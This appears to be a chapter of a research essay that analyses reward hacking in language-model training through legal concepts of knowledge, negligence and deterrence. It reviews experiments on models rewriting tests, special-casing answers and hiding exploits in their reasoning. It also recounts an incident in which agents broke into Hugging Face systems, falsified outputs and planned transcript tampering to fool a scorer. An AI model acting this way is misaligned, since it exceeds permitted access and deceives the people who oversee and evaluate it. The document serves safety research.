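Asking the question can also bias the answer. Users rarely ask whether a solution was what they wanted unless they suspect it wasn't, and a model trained to be agreeable may say it wasn't just to agree with them. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about honest solutions. If the model says those weren't what the user wanted either, its admissions are weak evidence of what it knew. Researchers can also show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy gives the same answer, the original model's answer may also come only from reading the transcript, without any access to what happened when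 it acted.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides evidence from the time of the act. If the shipping agent writes that the test is probably a mistake and that it will special-case the input anyway, there is little doubt that it recognized the exploit. It is much harder to infer innocence from a transcript without such a sentence.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models to use loopholes that left little or no trace in their reasoning. In one experiment, they placed the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. One problem is to count the ways a student can arrange seven books under certain restrictions, and the answer is 48. The trained model's reasoning looks like an ordinary solution until it claims that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48, the answer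 in the prompt, when the product is 96.

In a second experiment, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. A reader would find nothing wrong with the reasoning, because the exploit was only the minus sign.

These experiments do not show that the models knowingly hid anything. A model rewarded thousands of times for adding a minus sign may add it without representing this as contrary to anyone's wishes. The reasoning text is incomplete evidence, because a model that doesn't mention an exploit may have recognized it and left it out, or may never have recognized it. Wang and colleagues also warn that models under training pressure may learn to disguise their reasoning, so penalizing stated intent can make the statements less reliable.

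### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 produced a much richer record of stated reasoning. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Each agent had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, by using one specified weakness in a target program. Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not lead to the flag. Agents were clearly told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

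The evidence that the agents knew they were doing wrong is about as strong as stated reasoning can provide. METR found that they realized their activity was unethical and outside their assignment. They took part because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

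None of these motives would excuse an agent under a knowledge requirement. A person who steals to help a friend still knows that the goods belong to someone else. The motives are more useful at Wootton's second stage, when designers choose a remedy. If an agent cheats because its task is impossible, the designers need to write better tasks. If it joins in because other agents have asked for help, it may need training on when to refuse such requests.

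The agents' attempts at concealment are further evidence of what they knew. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that the agents had falsified in small, easily spotted tests. An agent has little reason to disguise a solution it considers legitimate, although it might do so if it expected the scoring program to misjudge honest work.

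METR's examples show that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Evidence that an agent recognized an exploit does not prove that it was willing to mislead people, or vice versa.

METR notes that the agents may have taken requests and assignments from one another as instructions, which could be another explanation for some of the behaviour. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that believed it had permission would resemble the misled version of the shipping agent. METR did not investigate this explanation, which fits poorly with reasoning in which agents describe an action as out of scope.

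The investigators also had trouble determining from individual transcripts what an agent knew. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful code change with an innocuous description. METR considered this plainly malicious and deceptive, but the AI system that first read the transcript for the investigators did not say so explicitly. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might even have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from other agents and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the code's owner.

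The investigators relied on AI systems to read much of the transcript material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

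This work took three investigators six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. A training run can contain millions of attempts. Designers could use a cheaper reader on shorter transcripts, but the expense illustrates why legislators wanted offences that did not require proof of knowledge.

The incident also supports Hart's point about attempts. METR did not see the agents find a general way to trick the scoring program during the period it studied, and many runs probably ended before the agents could submit anything. A rule that penalized only successful exploits would not have covered those runs, even if the agents clearly recognized what they were doing.

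### Removing the loophole

Wang and colleagues could not rely on stated reasoning to decide which responses were exploits, because their experiments were meant to measure how often that reasoning misleads. They used a counterfactual test instead. A response is an exploit if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole exists but fails once the loophole has gone. Let R be the score with the loophole and R* the score without it, so that

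X = 1 if R = 1 and R* = 0.

Courts test causation in a similar way, by asking whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Here the question is whether the response would have earned its reward without the loophole. The formula does not include K, the variable for recognition, or C, the variable for carelessness.

When the loophole is in the scoring program, the test is easy to run. The researchers score the same response again with a corrected program. For the shipping function, the designers would change the faulty test so that it expects 7 euros for a 2.5-kilogram parcel. The special-cased function still returns 4 and now fails. All three versions of the agent receive the same label because they wrote the same line. A function that follows the tariff passes the corrected test, even if it is written in an unusual way.

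A loophole in the prompt is harder to remove because it may have influenced the response, so the model has to attempt the problem again rather than just have its response rescored. Wang and colleagues did this after replacing the correct answer hidden in the prompt with a wrong one, which they describe as stricter than deleting the answer. Suppose a model can solve the problem but copies an answer when one is available. If the answer were deleted, the model would solve the problem and the test would miss the copying, whereas a model given a wrong answer copies it and fails.

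A model that never looks at the hidden answer but solves a problem only 60% of the time will fail 40% of single repeats by chance, and each failure would look like proof of copying. If researchers run five repeats and apply the label only when all five fail, the error falls to about 1%, while a model that copies every time still fails all five. A model that solves the problem itself might still use the hidden answer as a check and abandon its correct solution when the two disagree. Researchers would then label it an exploiter, although its original answer did not depend on the loophole.

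With these labels, Wang and colleagues could measure how well a separate language model detected exploits by reading the reasoning. They compared this monitor with their own method, TRACE, which cuts off the original model's reasoning at various points, forces an answer at each, and records how often those answers earn the reward. A model using a loophole can answer almost immediately, while one working out a solution usually needs most of its reasoning. TRACE flags a response if it reaches the reward earlier than the model typically did before training.

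The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of exploits found with the share of accusations that are correct. In one set of experiments on a small model trained on prompts containing the answers, the reader of the reasoning levelled off near 0.7 in mathematics, while TRACE came close to 1. In programming, the reader stayed below 0.1 and TRACE reached about 0.6. Researchers deliberately trained these models to exploit planted loopholes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often stated reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. But they show that a knowledge requirement based on reading the reasoning could miss most exploits of some kinds.

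TRACE and the counterfactual test both provide evidence of what an answer depended on, but not of whether the model recognized that dependence as unwanted. A model could use the disguised problem number like any other useful feature of the question. Showing that an answer depended on a loophole is therefore only a first step toward meeting a knowledge requirement.

The counterfactual test also requires knowing what the loophole is. Wang and colleagues knew it because they had inserted it themselves. In ordinary training, designers discover that the shipping test is wrong only after somebody notices the strange charge for 2.5-kilogram parcels. TRACE can help at this stage because it doesn't require a description of the loophole in advance. Wang and colleagues identified the loopholes they had planted by grouping responses by score and comparing the text of the problems.

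In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of discovery by building the loopholes into the test. They gave language models text-based games and a simulated file system. Some games had a hidden file containing the solution, and others had an error in the code that a player could use to win. Software recorded an exploit whenever the model opened the solution file or used the error. Across 12 models, exploits occurred in an average of 12.7% of runs for the hidden solution and 34.8% for the code error.

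Under this rule, opening the solution file counts as an exploit even if the model would have won without it. The rule is easier to apply than the counterfactual test, which requires repeating the attempt to see whether the file changed the result. But it also applies to a model that opens every file in a directory and then ignores what it finds.

Roth and colleagues' results suggest two ways to get evidence of knowledge without reading any reasoning. One is to give notice. When they ran three of the games with different instructions, explicit prohibitions on hacking reduced the rate of exploits for all five models tested, though not to zero. Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for an exploit that the prompt has just forbidden. Designers can make knowledge easier to prove by stating their wishes beforehand, as legislators do when they publish a statute.

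Repetition provides weaker evidence. Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of the word puzzle *Wordle* in succession, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A long series of visits to the file is not an accident, as a single visit might be, but a model that believed the file was a legitimate aid would also return to it. Repetition therefore helps to prove that a model intended to use the file, but it cannot prove that the model knew the designers objected.

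### Ascribing intentions

Lawyers who write about AI disagree on whether it is worth asking what an AI system intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current systems do not have intentions the way humans do, so a law that requires intention might exempt harm done through AI from liability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a public figure's crimes and it invents several. To win a defamation suit under American law, the public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to reduce the risk, as courts do with a badly designed product.

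Ayres and Balkin point out that judges already have two ways of dealing with actors whose minds are inaccessible or non-existent. A judge can ascribe an intention, for example by treating a person as having intended consequences that were substantially certain, or can compare the actor's conduct with an external standard such as reasonable care. They recommend both for AI. They would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for knowledge or recklessness, they would require reasonableness from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

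A knowledge requirement combined with this presumption gives the same results as a negligence rule, because K becomes 1 whenever C is 1. When the shipping agent adds its extra line without opening the exceptions file, undercharging for some parcels is foreseeable, so the agent would count as having intended it, even in the careless version. In the misled version, a reasonable agent would have believed that the lower charge was correct.

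Ayres and Balkin reject subjective standards mainly because these standards exist to protect human liberty, and AI programs have no liberty to protect. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the messages were threatening. Without such a requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs do not censor themselves in this way.

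The part about liberty applies to training, unlike the part about self-censorship. Training updates change behavior without relying on fear, so a detector that wrongly penalizes legitimate solutions still makes them rarer. Innocent conduct is then worth protecting because designers want good solutions, whether or not the system has rights. This alone does not justify a knowledge requirement, since a more accurate detector could provide the same protection.

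Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the lack of a human-like mind does not settle the question of intent. They call the opposing view "metaphysical denial" and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. In their view, the law has always used intent to allocate responsibility, and courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts. Their leading example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds.

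Gervais and Nay therefore propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They support the proposal with two experiments. One tests whether AI agents keep pursuing a coherent objective through a series of failures, and the other tests whether agents develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Unlike Ayres and Balkin's approach, theirs allows the answer to vary with what a particular system did.

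An assessment of this kind could consider whether the designers had forbidden the exploit, whether the agent tried again after an obstacle, and whether it disguised the result. The Hugging Face transcripts contain evidence on all three. But designers also want agents to persist at legitimate work, so persistence would have to count for little unless the agent had notice that its method was forbidden. A judge can weigh these factors and explain the conclusion, whereas a training program has to turn them into a single number for every attempt. If evaluators weighted the factors differently, the scores would again become inconsistent.

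Both proposals place responsibility on people and organizations rather than on the AI system. Ayres and Balkin want companies to bear the costs of the risks they create, and insist that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. Gervais and Nay attribute the system's conduct to identifiable people and organizations, and reject legal personhood for AI. The proposals' methods of inferring or presuming intention can help designers label an exploit, but their reasons for imposing liability concern human behaviour, whereas a training penalty changes the model and not the people who wrote a faulty test.

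The difference matters most when the task itself caused the problem. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, the creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. METR thinks such tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat. A court following Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people running the test had taken reasonable steps to reduce that risk. A penalty rule for exploits doesn't address their conduct, even if it identifies every knowing agent correctly.

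## What penalties without a fault test do in training

Designers who cannot establish what a model knew can still try to make exploits unrewarding. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it, given the chance and severity of punishment, than they could legally. For a coding agent, the legal alternative is an honest attempt at the task, which may fail.

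With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, honesty pays better under the condition given earlier, dp > 1 − s, where s is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, d the chance that a detector catches an exploit, and p the size of the penalty. Real detectors also flag some honest attempts. If f is the share of honest attempts they flag, an honest attempt earns s − fp, and the condition becomes

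(d − f)p > 1 − s.

A larger penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector only if the detector flags exploits more often than honest attempts (d > f).

Some training methods compare each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. That average lies between the average score of the exploits and that of the honest attempts, so exploits as a whole fall below it only when honest attempts at that task score higher on average. A model that solves most tasks honestly may therefore still learn to exploit the ones it cannot solve.

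### Penalties smaller than the gain

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of this kind on an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives two Python files. One contains some numbers, a target and a blank for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. The other contains the test for that expression. The model returns both files, so it can rewrite the test or change the puzzle.

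In one example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. The puzzle has an honest solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. One model failed to find it and rewrote the test to accept any expression. Another changed the target to 175, which it had already reached. The proxy reward is 1 in both cases, but a program can compute the true reward exactly, and with little compute, by checking the expression against the original puzzle.

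The tendency to exploit came largely from the training data. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the test, and trained smaller models to imitate them. About 1.2% of these were exploits, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They then trained the smaller models by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

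Only two of eight models learned to exploit the test without the imitation stage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had stayed honest without that stage, exploited the test in over 96% of its final answers when it was added. Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero even with the added stage. In a separate comparison with 2,000 examples each time, three smaller models generally began exploiting earlier when exploits made up 10% or 20% of the examples than when they made up 5%.

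Khalifa and colleagues tested their remedies on the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their penalty rule gives a reward of 1 for an honest success, 1 − p for an exploit and 0 for a failure, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. This is the rule R − pX with a perfect detector, so honest attempts have a higher expected reward than exploits when s > 1 − p.

| Penalty | Reward for an exploit | Honest success rate above which honesty pays better |
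|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |

An exploit still earns more reward than a failure at all three penalties, so the highest-reward policy is to attempt the puzzle honestly and cheat only when that fails. With a 60% success rate and a penalty of 0.5, this policy averages 0.8, compared with 0.6 for never cheating. The examples from o4-mini had shown this kind of last-resort cheating.

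The size of the penalty can even stop mattering on a puzzle that no honest attempt solves. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, a training algorithm whose standard version subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt is either a failure scoring 0 or an exploit scoring 1 − p, where p is the penalty, this division cancels out the 1 − p. Training then reinforces the exploit as strongly with a penalty of 0.75 as with no penalty. Only a penalty of at least 1 would remove that reinforcement.

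In practice, the penalties kept the exploit rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's rate of honest solutions recovered and kept rising. One likely reason is that the puzzles were within the model's ability. In a run with clean training data, it solved about 78% of them honestly, above even the 75% needed for the smallest penalty.

### What the detector looked for

The penalty formula refers to whether the model solved the puzzle, but the designers can apply it without knowing this. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the model can earn an undeserved reward in their environment only by altering the test or the puzzle, which a program can detect by comparing the files before and after. The detector therefore responds to a forbidden act, tampering with a file, rather than to a bad result.

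This makes strict liability unusually easy to apply, because the designers can describe the act completely in advance. Like any rule against an act, the detector would also flag a model that rewrites the test but solves the puzzle correctly, even though the formula gives that model full reward. It would miss the special-casing in the shipping function because that involves no tampering.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that the distinction between act and result affects what a model learns. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the real tests by defining a function called "run_tests" in its answer. In one experiment, they used perfect labels to remove every successful exploit from training, without subtracting any reward. Four of ten runs still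 ended in exploitation. Many of the remaining attempts redefined the tests but either solved the problem anyway or failed the replacement tests. Training could still reward the redefinition when it accompanied a correct solution, so the habit spread.

The Countdown penalty also reduced exploits that it did not directly target. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. Without a penalty in training, 38% of the solutions that passed HumanEval's visible tests were exploits, up from 3% before training. Increasing the penalty reduced this to 15%. On LeetCode, the rate fell from 14% to 3%.

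The exploits on these benchmarks were mostly special-casing. For example, one model wrote a function that recognized the two lists in the visible tests and returned the expected answer for each. A penalty for tampering with files therefore made special-casing less common on other tasks, although on HumanEval it was still five times as common as before training. These rates rely on the judgement of another language model, whose agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

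### Prohibitions, permission and clean data

Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the model not to cheat. In the lenient version, they asked it to leave the test alone and concentrate on the expression. In the strict version, they added, partly in capital letters, that any trick would invalidate the solution. Both instructions reduced exploits faster than the penalties did, but they also made the model worse at the task. The share of puzzles it solved honestly settled near 40% with the lenient instruction and fell to zero with the strict one.

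A low exploit rate is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works, because a model that has stopped solving anything can have one too. The result also complicates the case for giving notice. Prohibitions made exploits less common in the text-based games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, but those models were only being tested. In the Countdown experiment, the prohibition was in the prompt throughout training.

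Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. The model is told during training that an exploit is permitted, and that instruction is removed when the model is used. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the instruction described how to override the test and said that the test would then pass. The model exploited the loophole almost every time during training and almost stopped once the instruction was removed. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way. Honest performance again dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

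The best results came from removing the exploits from the worked solutions before the imitation stage. The exploit rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model reached the 78% success rate mentioned above, the highest of any condition. Removing the exploits requires an accurate check of every example, but only once. Khalifa and colleagues recommend this where the check is feasible, and penalties where it is not. In tort terms, the least burdensome precaution was available to the designers, who had supplied the bad examples.

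### Detectors that make random mistakes

Comparing files produces few mistakes, but most exploits are harder to recognize. Wong and colleagues studied how accurate a detector must be. They simulated detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by reversing the true labels of some attempts at random. The errors followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to take advantage of them.

An attempt in this environment earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. The penalty was also 3. With the 90% accurate detector, an exploit earned an average of

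3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When exploitation began to spread, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. The detector wrongly penalized 10% of them, so an honest attempt earned

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wong and colleagues describe these mistaken penalties as falling on correct attempts. The figure of 1.25 is correct only if they fall on 10% of all honest attempts, including failures, as random errors would. If they fell only on correct solutions, the average would be about 1.45. In either case, honest attempts get a higher average reward than exploits.

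At the model's initial 20% success rate, exploits and honest attempts both earn an average of 0.8, so the penalty starts to favour honesty only after the model has improved.

With the other two detectors, the same calculation favors the exploit. At 70% accuracy and a 35% success rate, an exploit earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so the designers would have to raise the penalty from 3 to almost 5 to reverse the incentive. At 50% accuracy, the detector is no better than a coin toss, so no penalty would help.

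More accurate simulated detectors led to less exploitation and better performance. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy also did at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. One real detector was a language model that read the answers, and the other was a probe, a small program that classifies attempts from the model's internal activity. Models can learn during training to avoid whatever a detector responds to, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a penalty will work.

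A detector's errors can also fall mainly on honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of exploits in code generation, includes a penalty based on the words in the submitted files, equal to ten times the detector's estimate of the probability that the attempt is an exploit. Two weaker detectors in the study gave honest passing solutions average estimates of 0.34 and 0.14. At the same rate, penalties based on those detectors would deduct an average of 3.4 and 1.4 from honest passing solutions.

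With the word-based penalty, 46% of passing attempts late in training were exploits, compared with 1.5% under the study's main method. On new problems, only 10% of attempts were honest successes. By then, the detector usually gave exploits lower estimates than honest solutions. This is equivalent to a negative d − f, so a larger penalty would make exploits more attractive.

### Penalties that are too light or too heavy

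Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the detector flagged an attempt. Small penalties, and detectors that missed most exploits, did not reduce exploitation. The model learned to exploit the tests despite the penalties it received, without first having to learn how to avoid the detector.

The deterrence condition explains why. On test data, the most cautious version of the probe caught 13% of exploits and wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest attempts. At those rates, a penalty equal to the reward for passing would favour honesty only if honest attempts succeeded at least about 88% of the time. The standard version caught 51% of exploits and wrongly flagged 9.6% of honest attempts, so with a penalty of half the reward, the required success rate would be about 79%. The model's success rate in the period that mattered was between 20% and 35%, well below both thresholds.

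Very heavy penalties can discourage honest attempts. If fp is greater than s, an honest attempt has a negative average score, and the model does better by producing something that the detector ignores. Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's suspicion score, so almost every attempt lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped making serious attempts. Some answers returned the input unchanged, and others printed "Hello, world!"

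The penalty therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. For a detector that never flags an empty answer, honesty is the best choice only if

(1 − s)/(d − f) < p < s/f,

where p is measured as a multiple of the reward for passing. At a 35% success rate, the standard probe leaves a range from about 1.6 to 3.6. The most sensitive version, which caught 88% of exploits but flagged almost 40% of honest attempts, leaves no range at all. Any penalty large enough to deter exploits would also make an honest attempt worse than an empty answer.

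These are average payoffs under fixed error rates, whereas a real detector's error rates change as the model changes. The calculation still shows a risk when designers cannot tell exploits from honest work with certainty, so they cannot simply raise the penalty until exploits disappear.

### When honest success is rare

Both limits on the penalty become easier to satisfy as s increases, so designers can weaken the incentive to exploit by choosing tasks that the model can solve. Wong and colleagues trained the same model on two problem sets of equal size, a harder one that it solved 20% of the time at the start and an easier one that it solved 49% of the time. Without any penalty, every run on the harder set ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set, where exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made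 little difference, so a lack of training time does not explain the lower rate.

Becker's condition alone would not predict this improvement, because without a penalty, an exploit that always passes is worth at least as much as an honest attempt on either set. But the updates depend on how much more reward an exploit earns than the other attempts at the same task. At the initial success rates, its average advantage over an honest attempt is 80% of the passing reward on the harder set and 51% on the easier one. When every honest attempt succeeds, an exploit earns no more than an honest one.

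A medical experiment in the same study suggests that the condition also applies outside programming. The model answered patients' questions, each followed by a question suggesting a correct or incorrect diagnosis. It earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise. These are the same rewards as in the Countdown experiment with a penalty of 0.5.

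When the patient's suggestion is wrong, answering honestly earns more reward on average only if the model finds the physician's answer more than half the time. On the standard training questions, its initial success rate was 25%, and it learned to agree with patients. Wong and colleagues call this suboptimal because correct answers earn more, but a model that rarely finds the correct answer rarely gets the higher reward. They later improved the detectors and switched to easier training questions, on which the initial success rate was 56%. Together, these changes reduced the exploit rate to that of a model trained without the loophole.

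*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that scarce rewards for honest solutions encourage exploitation. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. At first, the models often replaced the tests with checks that their solutions could not pass. After about ten steps, they turned to honest solutions, but few of these succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail.

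To test the explanation, Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to exploiting the tests. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini did not exploit the tests at any point. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of these problems and still returned to exploiting the tests.

### A judge's opinion or an internal signal

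Wu and Tang then compared two ways of penalizing attempts when the designers do not specify the forbidden act. The first penalizes an attempt if another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, flags it as an apparent exploit of the tests. The second, which they call advantage modification, uses the internal activity of the model being trained.

Wu and Tang build the internal measure from pairs of sentences they wrote about situations unrelated to programming. In one pair, one worker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and another fixes the problem. The average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence gives a direction that they associate with taking shortcuts. They measure each attempt along this direction and express the result as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for its group.

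Advantage modification reduces the reward r only when z is positive. One version subtracts αz, where α controls the strength of the penalty. The other multiplies the reward:

r′ = r(1 − ασ(z)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The table gives results for models trained with the loophole, except for the last row, which describes models trained without it. Wu and Tang measured exploit rates with the loophole open and the share of LeetCode problems solved with it closed.

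| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Subtracting version | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying version | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplying version did best, followed by the judge. The order was the same on HumanEval, where Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% of tasks after training without a penalty, 61.2% with the judge and 65.2% with the multiplying version. The comparison slightly favours advantage modification, because Wu and Tang chose its strength after trying several values on Phi-4-mini. None of the penalties fully restored performance to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

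The difference between the two versions of advantage modification fits the deterrence condition. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, a successful exploit earns 3.5 and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. For an exploit with z = 1 and α = 2, the strength given in the table, subtraction leaves 1.5, which is still more than a failure earns, while multiplication leaves −1.6. With α = 1, multiplication leaves 0.9, and the exploit rate for Phi-4-mini was 84.0%. Raising α to 2 cut the rate to 24.9%, and further increases made little difference.

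In advantage modification, Wu and Tang use the model's internal activity only to detect exploits. They penalize any attempt whose shortcut score is above average, whether or not the model recognized the exploit as unwanted. The method can look like a test of knowledge because it uses internal activity, and especially because some of the sentences describe someone deliberately gaming a metric. Directions that Wu and Tang had associated with deception and with awareness of being evaluated were much less closely related to exploitation.

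Because the score is relative, some honest attempts will usually score above average even in a group without exploits. At α = 2, the multiplying version takes away their whole reward or more. But when Wu and Tang applied this penalty to training without the loophole, the share of LeetCode problems solved barely changed. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8% either way. These averages don't show whether the penalty fell more heavily on unusual correct solutions.

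## Why the right outcome can still teach the wrong habit

The penalties described so far work better when the detector is more accurate, but even a perfect detector may not be enough. Wong and colleagues' runs with perfect labels suggest this, although a rule against redefining the tests would have caught the attempts that spread the habit. In 2025 another group produced a case that no rule about the submitted code could catch, because every solution they trained on was honest.

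### Training on honest solutions only

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming tasks, each with a few tests. One test in each task was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one, as with the 2.5-kilogram parcel. They then proceeded in four steps.

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this instruction it special-cased 28% of the time.
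2. They sampled ten answers per task and kept only honest ones. A language model did the sorting, and one of the researchers then checked the results by hand and removed two or three exploits it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction from the examples, so that each honest answer appeared to follow an ordinary request.
4. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the answers, including the written reasoning, and tested it on new tasks of the same kind.

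After training on examples with the instruction removed, the model special-cased more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on the same answers made the model special-case less often. The answers and labels were identical in both cases, so only the missing instruction can explain the difference.

Its effect probably came through the reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mention a test, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that one of the tests is wrong. In one example, the model notices that a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considers adding a condition to work around the error, then writes a function that returns the true minimum. This reasoning is a response to the instruction while the instruction is present, but once the instruction is gone, the model learns to think about special-casing when nobody has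 mentioned it.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on these answers. GPT-4o special-cased more afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often special-cased before training, did so less. For every model, deleting the instruction led to more special-casing than keeping it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how training on the same examples could raise one model's exploit rate and lower another's. Suppose a model considers special-casing on 10% of tasks and does it in half of those cases, for an exploit rate of 5%. If training makes it consider special-casing on 50% of tasks but do it in only 30% of those cases, the rate triples to 15%. A second model already considers special-casing on 90% of tasks and does it in 80% of those cases, for a rate of 72%. Training can't raise the 90% much, so it mostly teaches this model to finish honestly. If the 80% falls to 50%, its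 exploit rate drops to 45%.

This is a small result from one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think the effect is almost certainly not why frontier models exploit tests today. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompt that produces an attempt is normally also the prompt used in the update, so the mismatch introduced in the third step doesn't arise. Their more general concern is that if some part of training makes a model reason more about exploits, it may exploit more, however good the detector is.

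### Reasons or reasoning text

The experiment started an argument about what training reinforces. The researcher who had suggested the experiment saw the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens the computation that led to it. If he is right, the reason for an action matters as well as the action, and a rule that scores only the submitted code doesn't account for that reason.

One critic argued that training on a piece of reasoning clearly makes similar text more probable, but does not necessarily strengthen the internal process that first produced the text. An update makes the same words more likely through whatever change is easiest, and that change could involve a different process. The critic thought the claim about strengthening the original process was probably true to a large extent, but that the experiment had tested only whether similar text became more probable.

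The design also makes the stronger claim hard to test. The process that originally produced the reasoning included reading an instruction to pass the tests. That instruction was missing during training, so the update could not have strengthened exactly the same process.

A natural follow-up experiment would train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If exploitation still increased, something in the honest code would have to carry the influence of the original instruction. Two commenters guessed that the effect would mostly disappear, and the researchers agreed that the test would be informative.

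Even the weaker claim is a problem for outcome-only penalties, because all 146 answers get full reward under the rule R − pX. But a penalty on suspicious reasoning would also fall on answers in which the agent noticed that the test was wrong, which a shop would want it to do.

### The same exploit with permission

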